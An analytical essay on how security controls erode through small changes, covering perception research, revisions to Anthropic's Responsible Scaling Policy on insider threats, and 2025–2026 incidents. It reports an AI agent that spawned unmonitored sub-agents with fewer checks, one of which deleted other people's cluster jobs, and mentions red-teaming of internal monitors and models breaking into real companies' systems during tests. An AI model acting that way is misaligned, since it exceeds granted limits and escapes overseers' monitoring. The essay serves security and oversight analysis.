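Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found a likely reason for the difference. They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person judged 600 dots without feedback and another 600 with feedback on whether each answer was right. In both halves, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the 2018 experiments. With feedback, they called fewer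 dots blue. They could tell the colours apart equally well in both halves, so only their standard for calling a dot blue had changed.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can observe about their own answers. People without feedback notice that they keep answering "not blue" and may compensate by answering "blue" more often. People with feedback see their mistakes, and when blue dots are rare, more of those mistakes are false alarms. They cut down on false alarms and miss more blue dots as a result.

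In a second experiment with 48 people and a set of rounded and bumpy shapes, those who started with feedback kept their cautious standard after the feedback stopped, while those who started without it widened the category.

An engineer who is wrongly refused access will probably complain soon, but when a reviewer approves a change that gives someone too much power, there may be no sign of the mistake for months, or ever. Lyu and colleagues told their participants about both kinds of mistake, so they didn't test this situation. But if their explanation is right, hearing only about wrong refusals should make a reviewer even more likely to approve requests. The baggage check would then be a better guide to access review than the mock ethics board, even though the ethics board looks more like access review.

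Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests in everyday use, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved just as many. Suppose a user gets 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful, and refuses 70. Those 70 might include all ten harmful requests or none, and the approval rate would be 93% either way. To measure attention, researchers would have to insert requests that users should refuse and count how many get approved.

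Still, the figure shows how rarely people refuse when approving things is part of their normal work. A user who refuses delays their own task. A colleague reviewing an access rule loses less by refusing, but may know less about why the change is needed. Larkfield's central administrator, who approved everyone each quarter, was in the colleague's position.

### Showing the same trend in a different form

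Reviewers might notice more if the change were presented to them in a better way. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) tested the effect of presentation using a slow trend that most people experience without paying much attention. In experiments with 799 people in total, some participants saw continuous data, such as a town's average winter temperature over the years. Others saw yes/no data showing an equivalent trend, such as whether the lake froze each winter.

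People who saw the yes/no data rated climate change's effect on the town higher than people who saw the temperatures, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the yes/no group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the other group. That is a moderate difference, and plenty of people who saw the temperatures still noticed the trend. In the NOMIS Foundation's *How to break through climate apathy*, Rachit Dubey, the study's senior author, said that people who saw only the gradual data perceived a 12% smaller impact.

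*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that people who saw the lake data even perceived a larger change in temperature than people who saw the temperatures themselves. The main result held when the researchers used real lakes and real temperatures instead of an invented town.

The researchers ran a follow-up with 398 people to look for the cause. Participants who saw yes/no data were more likely to report a point where the pattern shifted, and they agreed more closely on when it happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" of sudden change because the underlying trend was gradual.

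An access system could use the same idea. A chart of the number of names on Larkfield's official list would stay flat at twelve. A row of answers to "Can anyone copy the weights alone?" would show "no" until change C and "yes" from then on. This shift is real, unlike the one in the lake data, and a manager could understand it without reading the rules.

But a yes/no display doesn't show changes that leave the answer the same. If a company lost nine of its twelve approvers one by one, but copying the weights still took two people, the answer to whether one person could copy them alone would stay "no" throughout. The company would have to ask other questions too, such as whether any two people could copy the weights together, and decide in advance which answers it would accept.

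The sudden switch could also lead managers to blame the wrong thing. If they saw the answer turn to "yes" at change C, they might reverse only C and consider the matter closed. The service account and the review rule, which had brought the company within one step of that answer, would remain in place, and any two evaluation engineers could still copy the weights.

The climate experiments may be better evidence for the value of showing history than for the value of yes/no data. Every participant saw many years on one chart, whereas comparing one step with the next shows no trend in any format. The participants also gave opinions about a town and had no decision to make, so the experiments don't show whether a reviewer who found the change more striking would refuse it.

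### How far these tasks are from access review

In nearly all of this research, a participant could make the right decision by looking at one item. A $14 estimate for a $10 jar is wrong whatever came before it, and so is calling a purple dot blue. At Larkfield, the problem came from the combination of edits. The experiments measure whether people keep to a standard over time, but not whether they can work out that three acceptable edits add up to something unacceptable, which seems to be a harder and quite different skill.

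The participants also saw every item in the series themselves. Someone's standard can drift only if they have seen enough of the series to get used to it. A storage engineer who reviews one change a year doesn't see enough, so the psychology of drifting standards hardly applies to them.

Professional reviewers have some advantages over a student who has half a second to look at a dot. They can take an hour over a difficult edit, ask its author questions and consult a written policy. A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed. But Lyu and colleagues cite research in which experts also found fewer targets when targets were rare. Dangerous access changes are probably much rarer than the 2% of bags that held weapons in the simulated baggage check, so a reviewer might go years without seeing one and have no way to practise.

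A more direct experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could recruit working engineers and give them a realistic set of access rules to maintain. One group would review a single edit that let one person copy the weights. The other would review the same change split into five edits, mixed in with ordinary work over several weeks. If 25% of the first group approved the single edit and 40% of the second approved all five parts, about 150 engineers in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. A third group could see the effective permissions beside each edit, which would help show whether reviewers miss the change because they aren't paying attention or because they lack information.

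## Anthropic's published security policy, 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. All nine are on its website, so outsiders can read them even though they can't watch an AI developer's staff review access rules. Each version deals with the theft of model weights, so readers can compare which insiders the company's security must withstand under each one.

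Anthropic changed its public security promises several times between 2023 and 2026. These changes don't show that anyone at the company gained or lost access, and in at least one case the company's practice was stricter than what it had promised.

### The first three versions

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Models that could do more harm in the wrong hands were assigned higher levels, which required stricter protections. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

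For ASL-3, Anthropic committed to security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense. Its definition of non-state attackers covered hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but didn't mention employees. Anthropic addressed employees in a separate list of security commitments, where it wrote that insider threat programmes "should be hardened to require multi-party controls". Staff were to reach the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and an internal team of testers was to look for ways an insider could attack.

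Version 1.0 didn't exclude any group of employees, but it didn't promise to stop all of them either. The term "multi-party controls" suggests that the smallest sufficient group would have at least two people, yet Anthropic didn't specify which actions would need a second person. In its sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic set the more ambitious goal of making theft prohibitively costly for a state "even with the help of a significant number of employees", though it warned that the details would probably change.

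Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was clearer, listing "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would "mitigate most insider risk", but that "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" were out of scope. State programmes that specifically targeted the company, for instance by compromising an insider, were also out of scope. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would add little to the harm such groups could already do.

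Anthropic removed the words "multi-party controls" from the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.0 because it had decided to specify outcomes instead of particular controls. On the same day, it published a separate list of planned controls, which it called "non-binding", that included multi-party authorisation for access to weights. It had two-person control in operation by May 2025. Anyone who compared only the policy texts might have concluded that Anthropic had abandoned multi-party controls.

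Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 2.1, of March 2025, left the insider footnote unchanged but split a threshold that the footnote affects. Version 2.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could either do all the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. Such a model needed at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to require stronger security that could stop states. Version 2.1 made these two abilities separate thresholds. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher now needed ASL-3 security and a written argument about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Of the two thresholds, only the one for dramatic acceleration required ASL-4 security. More therefore depended on the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic narrowed six weeks later.

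### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. The list of attackers did not change and still included "internal employees", but the footnote now committed Anthropic to "mitigate basic insider risk" and put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope.

"Sophisticated" refers here to having or being able to request access to the systems that process weights, not to skill. A basic insider is someone without such access. A new graduate with the right permission is therefore sophisticated, and a brilliant hacker in the sales department is basic. (The definitions overlap, since an employee who could request access but hasn't done so fits both.)

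An exclusion defined this way can grow without anyone editing the policy. At Larkfield, the five evaluation engineers would have started as basic insiders. Change B probably gave them access to a system that processes weights, so Larkfield would no longer have had to protect itself against them. Anyone who can copy the weights without help is out of scope almost by definition, so the footnote excludes the people with the most concentrated access.

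The change attracted attention because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, on 22 May, and switched on the ASL-3 protections. No model had needed those protections before, so the footnote had never been tested. Under its policy, Anthropic first had to write a report arguing that it met the standard, and the new footnote reduced what it had to argue. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then had to accept the report.

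Anthropic was about to be bound by the standard for the first time, so it had good reason to check that the wording was precise and that it could honestly claim to comply, and this may explain the change. It may also have been unable to meet the old wording. The changelog doesn't show whether Anthropic's controls in May 2025 satisfied version 2.1, which is the information needed to tell these explanations apart.

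Anthropic had once before relaxed a requirement after missing it. In 2024, it finished a round of model tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed. Anthropic disclosed this, said the extra days had made the tests better, and extended the interval to six months in version 2.0. The change seems sensible, but a company could give much the same explanation for dropping a requirement that was merely inconvenient.

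### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the company's reasons for the 2025 footnote. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests, than from theft. It reasoned that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. For AI research, it was worried that an AI system would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

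The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because theft can lead to the situation that Anthropic feared. An employee who copied the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't patch it the way it can patch a jailbreak. The argument also depends on the number of employees being small, but Anthropic didn't say how many there were.

A small number would mainly ease concerns about spread. It would do little to address the worry about coups that Davidson and colleagues raised, though they had in mind AI far more advanced than Claude Opus 4, and the footnote covered only ASL-3.

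Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change on the forum LessWrong shortly after Anthropic activated the protections. He objected to a company lowering a requirement just before having to meet it, and he doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic hadn't explained what counted as a system that processes weights, and he thought the phrase might cover a large fraction of its technical staff.

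Greenblatt also pointed out that criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. He was therefore sceptical that Anthropic could be well protected against organised cybercrime groups, which were still in scope, if it wasn't protected against the employees whose accounts they would steal. I don't think a definition in a footnote can answer this objection. The two threats do differ, because a thief with a stolen account may not know how the monitoring works and can't easily talk a colleague into approving a request, but two-person control would help against both stolen accounts and malicious employees.

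His less obvious point is that security-minded employees can most easily judge their company's security by asking whether they could steal the weights themselves. An engineer who found a way to copy the weights without help would have had good grounds under version 2.1 to report that Anthropic was breaking its policy, but under version 2.2 might have found nothing that the policy forbids.

Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's reasons, pointing out that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model below the ASL-4 thresholds. Some of those models could speed up AI research considerably, which would give other developers or governments a strong motive to steal them. Under version 2.0, Anthropic expected to guard against states stealing a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. After the split in version 2.1 and one further revision, the policy did not require protecting such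 a model from an employee with access to the weights.

### Staff at partner companies

Anthropic's models also run on machines that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued on the site that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The policy required security that could withstand attackers including "corporate espionage teams". Habryka thought that a cloud company could take the model weights from its own data centres if its senior management wanted them. He didn't claim that any company had done so.

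An Anthropic employee who works on security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere its models ran, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions for partners. The employee couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Outsiders can't check this assurance, but it does at least rule out reading the policy as exempting cloud deployments.

The footnote doesn't specify whose insiders it means, which leaves room for this kind of dispute. Anthropic didn't commit to stopping a cloud engineer with access to the servers if that person counts as a sophisticated insider, but it did if the engineer counts as an outsider acting for a rival company. Version 2.2 required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, but didn't settle how to classify the partner's staff. Version 1.0 had a simpler rule, requiring contracts that bound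 distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures.

### From commitments to recommendations

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Until then, it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that this commitment could backfire, because if one developer paused to improve its protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

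The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards these goals and has promised to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

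Version 3.0 was a slightly less sharp break from earlier versions than it seems, because its central idea had already appeared as an exception in version 2.1. A footnote in that version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

Anthropic also removed the list of attackers and its footnote about insiders. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". Those protections date from May 2025 and were designed for a standard that excluded sophisticated insiders. The exclusion still applies, but readers now have to look in the changelog or follow a link to find it.

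This plan includes a kind of baseline comparison, since Anthropic commits to keeping its measures at least as robust as its original ones. Anthropic names the original classifiers as the minimum for the filters on weapons questions. For security, it refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls", which would be much harder to hold it to.

### Controls that bind the chief executive

Version 3.0 also contains the broadest statement about insiders in any of the nine versions. Once AI can do, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that its models would not significantly help "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that stop people, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting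 around the company's rules on using its models.

Davidson and colleagues had called for security against senior executives the year before, and version 1.0 didn't go that far. But this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to putting its own chief executive under controls. Its plan for the same threshold lists security research, outside review of its risk reports and the use of AI to look for worrying behaviour in internal logs.

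The recommendation comes closer to a commitment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development if necessary. In the second, all the relevant competitors can already make such an argument, and Anthropic would match or exceed their protections. The first deserves some credit, because Davidson and colleagues worry most about a single company far ahead of the rest.

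The wording on insiders is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and in version 3.4, but the threshold at which it applies has changed. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.1, models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress compared with what it would have been without AI's contribution. In version 3.4, the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much.

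Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year with little help from AI, and would since have slowed to 4 if AI weren't keeping it at 10. This could cross the threshold under version 3.1, because 10 is more than twice the 4 units expected without AI's help, but not under version 3.4, which compares the current pace with the earlier pace of 10. Anthropic explained that a steady pace may just stay steady and that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim for the threshold. But in this example the recommendation about insiders would no longer apply, even though the insiders would have the same powerful models. As with change A at Larkfield, reading the rule alone isn't enough to tell what it does.

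### Who gets to check

Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a larger role in oversight. The Trust gained the power to request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its protections against them. It also gained the power to approve the choice of reviewers and the right to regular briefings. These changes make it harder for a few executives to control how the company judges its own risks. However, the Trust's new powers don't cover individual permissions, and the board still approves policy changes after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent.

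Version 3.4, of July 2026, is harder to classify. Anthropic previously had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some of the information was highly sensitive and that the company was growing. Limiting who sees sensitive information is ordinary good security. However, it also leaves fewer people able to notice that something important is missing from the public version, and the policy relies on employees to raise that concern.

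The July 2026 change gave staff less access than the version before it, but more than versions 1.0 and 2.0. Under version 2.0, regular staff got only summaries of the equivalent reports, and a subset of staff got a minimally redacted version. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised evaluation results to the board and the Trust, and didn't mention the rest of the staff.

Version 3.4 also clarified that Anthropic may divide an external review among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them evaluates each part. This lets specialists review what they know best, but it could repeat what happened at Larkfield, where each team reviewed its own part and nobody reviewed the combination.

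### Each version beside the last and beside the first

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every insertion and deletion since the previous version. The table shows whether Anthropic listed one on its policy page as of August 2026.

| Version | Compared with the previous version | Compared with version 1.0 | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | First version | Multi-party controls; no insiders excluded | Not applicable |
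| 2.0 (October 2024) | Lists employees as attackers; excludes highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders; drops "multi-party controls" | Clearer about employees, but with an exclusion | No |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Same insider wording; splits the AI research threshold | As for 2.0 | No |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Excludes anyone with access to systems that process weights, and all state-compromised insiders | Much narrower | Yes |
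| 3.0 (February 2026) | Removes the list of attackers; keeps ASL-3 protections; recommends controls on all insiders at a future threshold | Narrower commitment, broader recommendation | No |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same insider wording; redefines the threshold | As for 3.0 | Yes |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | No insider change listed; gives the Trust more powers | As for 3.0, with more outside oversight | Yes |
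| 3.3 (May 2026) | No insider change listed | As for 3.2 | Yes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Same insider wording; narrows one route to the threshold; guarantees fewer staff the unredacted reports | As for 3.2, with more information promised to staff | Yes |

The missing redlines include those for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites. Their absence may not matter much, since a redline of a complete rewrite is mostly crossed-out text. The lack of one for version 2.1 is harder to explain, because Anthropic described the changes as minor and a short redline would have been easy to read.

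Every redline compares a version with the one before it. The policy likewise only requires Anthropic to record how each version differs from "the prior draft", so readers who want the third column of the table must work it out themselves, which they can do because Anthropic has kept the old versions online.

Most of the narrowing between versions 1.0 and 2.2 happened in version 2.2 itself, so the table isn't a very good example of erosion by many tiny steps. A careful reader of that one change could catch the narrowing, as Greenblatt did. The combined effect of versions 2.1 and 2.2 was easier to miss, because someone checking the May footnote against the March text would have had no particular reason to reread the thresholds.

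### What the law requires when a framework changes

Anthropic wrote its own rules for changing the policy, but two outside sets of rules now cover such policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

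Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", so developers first decide for themselves whether a change qualifies, though the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. The 2025 footnote came before the law took effect, but it shows how widely such judgements can differ. Anthropic called the change minor, while Greenblatt thought it might be a large reduction in security.

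A developer probably wouldn't have to justify a series of immaterial changes. The law refers to a modification, which most naturally means the edit the developer is making now, and has no rule for adding edits together. The attorney general might argue that a developer had split one material change into pieces to avoid explaining it, but that would be much harder to argue if different people had made the edits for unrelated reasons over two years. The developer would still have to publish the framework it was actually following, so the public could see the result but might never learn the reason for it.

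SB 53 may not apply directly to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In that case, an edit to the policy would raise the question of whether a change is material under SB 53 only if Anthropic also changed the document it uses to comply.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic has signed, is stricter about small changes. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give every update to their safety framework, material or not, a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework has to state which attackers, including insiders, the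 signatory's security is meant to withstand, so an edit like the 2025 footnote would be difficult to leave out.

A changelog like this still describes one step at a time. The Code also requires signatories to assess at least once a year whether the framework as a whole is adequate and whether they are following it, which comes closer to a baseline comparison. That assessment could catch a series of small cuts because it compares the current text with current risks. But it doesn't require anyone to return to the first version and ask whether they would have approved all the changes at once.

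## Safeguard exemptions at Anthropic that went unnoticed, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic published its policy changes, so critics could object to them within days. Outsiders can't see exemptions inside its systems in the same way, and Anthropic itself overlooked one for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers of its models, describes that lapse and a smaller one involving an AI agent.

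### A flag meant for internal use

To improve a model, developers pay people to talk to it and judge its answers. Many of the people who do this for Anthropic work for outside vendors and access the models through what the company calls human feedback platforms.

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms. The traffic carried a flag, a marker that changes how the system handles a request. Anthropic had intended this flag only for internal use.

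A flag like this can have a sensible purpose. Researchers measuring how much a model could help someone make a weapon need to see the answers that a filter would block.

But this flag also switched off the logging. Normally, when a classifier catches a dangerous request, it leaves a record that can reach a reviewer. The contractors' traffic produced no such records. The conversations were saved, but nothing marked the ones worth reading, so anyone looking for misuse would have had to search the raw transcripts. It isn't clear why Anthropic gave one flag both effects. The reason may have resembled the one for change D at Larkfield, since staff who routinely ask dangerous questions for their job would trigger too many false alarms for reviewers to handle.

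Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, or around 2,700 each on average. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic later wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two weapons scenarios, in which individuals or small groups with limited resources try to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors as a red-teamer, who tests a model by trying to get harmful answers out of it.

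### Why the February report missed it

Anthropic published the first of these assessments, its *Risk Report* (2026), in February, when the gap had existed for about nine months. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections and said it expected its access controls for exemptions to evolve.

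So Anthropic already knew that exemptions needed care, but it seems to have been thinking of users who request an exemption and whom staff then check. The contractors had much the same exemption, though no one at Anthropic had checked them. The company has since explained that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Anthropic's records of vetted users may have been accurate, like Larkfield's official list. An auditor could have checked every name on them and still missed the contractors.

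The missing logs would have made the gap harder to spot. Someone who looked for classifier alerts from the human feedback platforms would have found none, just as they would have if the filter had been on and all 50,000 people had behaved well.

The contractors had little reason to report the problem either. The missing filter made their work slightly easier, and most of them probably did not know there should have been one.

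### What Anthropic found in the transcripts

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially "dual-use", meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon.

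This is decent evidence about the 62. It is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts, and Anthropic explains in a footnote why that matters. If a red-teaming job was the obvious way in for someone with bad intentions, their questions would be among the 378 and would look like ordinary work. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from those 378, and exactly one of the 378 was malicious, the chance that staff read it is about 8%. Even with ten malicious transcripts, the chance of reading at least one is only about 57%, and the reader would still have to recognise it as malicious.

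Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It reasoned that a person would need a model's help repeatedly over weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi agrees that sustained help is more dangerous, but thinks a single conversation could also matter a lot, because someone who has solved most of the problems and is stuck on one may need only one good answer.

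Anthropic's conclusion is probably right anyway, mainly because very few people want to build such a weapon, which would be true even if nobody had reviewed the transcripts.

The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the conversations. If it had kept them for 30 days, a search in April 2026 would have covered only the last of the eleven months.

### The revised risk estimate

Anthropic went back and changed its February rating. It now assesses the risk that its models posed at that time as low, where it had originally published very low. (In the same August report, it also raised its rating for misaligned AI from very low to low, but that was because of incidents in cybersecurity tests and had nothing to do with the contractors.)

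Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is more informative than moving up one step on a scale of words, which gives readers little information. If a risk assessment leaves out 50,000 people with unfiltered access, its other conclusions deserve less confidence too, including those in which nobody has found a problem.

thezvi thought this was the right thing to worry about, and was more troubled by how long such mistakes last, and on what scale, than by the fact that they happen. There was soon another example. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests only when it investigated in July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

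### The agent that deleted other people's work

The second incident involved one employee and an AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself. The most detailed account is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), an article that covers Anthropic's report from a security point of view.

Anthropic uses AI models to review records of its internal agents' actions and flag worrying behaviour. Staff then examine around 50 cases a week by hand. This monitoring covers most internal users, but it didn't cover the employee in question, whose AI use the company wasn't logging at all.

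The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start other agents, which ran unmonitored and with fewer checks than usual. One of them deleted many jobs, the programs people had left running on the cluster.

Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. It can't confirm this, because no monitoring record exists.

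Like the Larkfield example, this incident came from a combination of arrangements, in this case three. Leaving an employee's AI use unlogged for a while matters little if the work is harmless. Old instructions do little damage on a machine with nothing valuable on it, and people who work on a sensitive cluster need access to it. A reviewer looking at any one of these arrangements would have had to know about the other two to see the danger.

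People found out because the jobs disappeared, not through monitoring. An agent that had read or copied something without removing anything might never have been noticed, so the incidents companies discover this way will tend to be those that cause visible disruption.

Anthropic had already invited some outside scrutiny of its monitoring. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways to defeat it and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi at first thought this was fine, but was persuaded otherwise when Opus, one of Anthropic's models, disagreed during editing.

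### What is known about approvals

The accounts by The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi don't document a sequence of approved changes for either incident. They don't show who put the internal flag on the contractors' traffic, whether it was a deliberate decision, or whether anyone reviewed it. They also don't explain why one employee's use of AI went unlogged or who wrote the old instructions.

The known facts about the flag fit several histories. An engineer could have applied it to the human feedback platforms by mistake in a single edit. Anthropic could have given it to a few red-teamers who needed it, then to a few more contractors, until every contractor had it. Or the company could have built the platforms on infrastructure where the flag was already on, so that contractors inherited an exemption designed for staff. The last possibility has a little support, since Anthropic's own teams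 and the contractors were using the same infrastructure.

The timing is evidence against gradual erosion, at least after May 2025, because the filters had never covered the contractors.

This would have been difficult for both methods of review. A reviewer making a step comparison in May 2025 would have seen Anthropic add a new filter with what looked like a narrow exception for internal use, a clear improvement on having no filter. To find out how wide the exception was, the reviewer would have had to check which traffic carried the flag.

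Comparing the April 2026 settings with a baseline copied in May 2025 would also have missed the flaw, because it was already in the May 2025 settings and the comparison would have shown no change for the contractors. The comparison would have worked only against a statement of whom Anthropic meant to exempt. With such a statement, even a crude check might have been enough, such as counting the people whose requests skipped the filters and asking why there were 50,000.

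Outside reviewers have not yet supplied the missing details of this history. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it and called their review "relatively lightweight". The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August report when Anthropic published it. Anthropic redacted one further incident in full, so there may be other relevant cases that the public can't see.

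### Wide access and missing evidence

The contractor gap spread access across around 50,000 contractors rather than concentrating it. Each could act alone, like the three engineers at Larkfield, but none gained an advantage over the rest, and the flag didn't let anyone copy the weights. The incident therefore doesn't directly support Davidson and colleagues' worry about exclusive access.

The flag exempted people it wasn't meant for and removed the records that could have led someone to question the exemption. Neither problem depended on the number of people covered, so the same thing could happen with a flag that covered three senior engineers. It would probably be harder to find, since three people produce far less traffic than 50,000 and a missing filter on their requests would look quite normal.

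It would also be less clear in that smaller case who was entitled to the exemption. Anthropic can say without hesitation that it never meant to exempt tens of thousands of people it hadn't vetted. But if three senior engineers had the same exemption, somebody could easily come up with a justification afterwards, and without a record of the original decision it would be hard to tell whether the justification was true.

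The agent incident comes closer to concentrated access. One employee set off actions on a sensitive cluster without needing anyone else's approval, and the actions left no monitoring record. But it isn't clear that the employee gained any new permissions. The agents had more freedom to act without checks than anyone had intended, which increases what an employee can do in practice even if their permissions stay the same.

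### Anthropic's remedies

The filter gap ended in April 2026. Anthropic has said it disclosed failures like this one partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when the report came out.

For the agent incident, Anthropic reported that it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from running with fewer checks. It also acknowledged that its monitoring still missed some employees and some activity on very sensitive clusters.

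Anthropic announced further measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The announcement mainly responded to the break-ins during tests and didn't mention the contractors, but some of the measures apply to the same weaknesses. Anthropic had extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by agents using its frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intended. These controls would address the agent incident quite directly, but they weren't finished at the time, and Anthropic described them as a defence against accidents, not against employees who weaken the protections on purpose.

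Other measures date from a security drive that began in early April, for which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It retired old infrastructure settings and some internal services that different teams had shared. This seems well aimed, because forgotten instructions contributed to one incident and staff and contractors shared infrastructure in the other. Anthropic also uses software to review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, though this check, too, may only compare each version with the one before it.

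More monitoring helps only if people act on what it finds. In the same post, Anthropic described a separate problem in which automated monitors had flagged some of its model training environments as flawed, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The environments therefore stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

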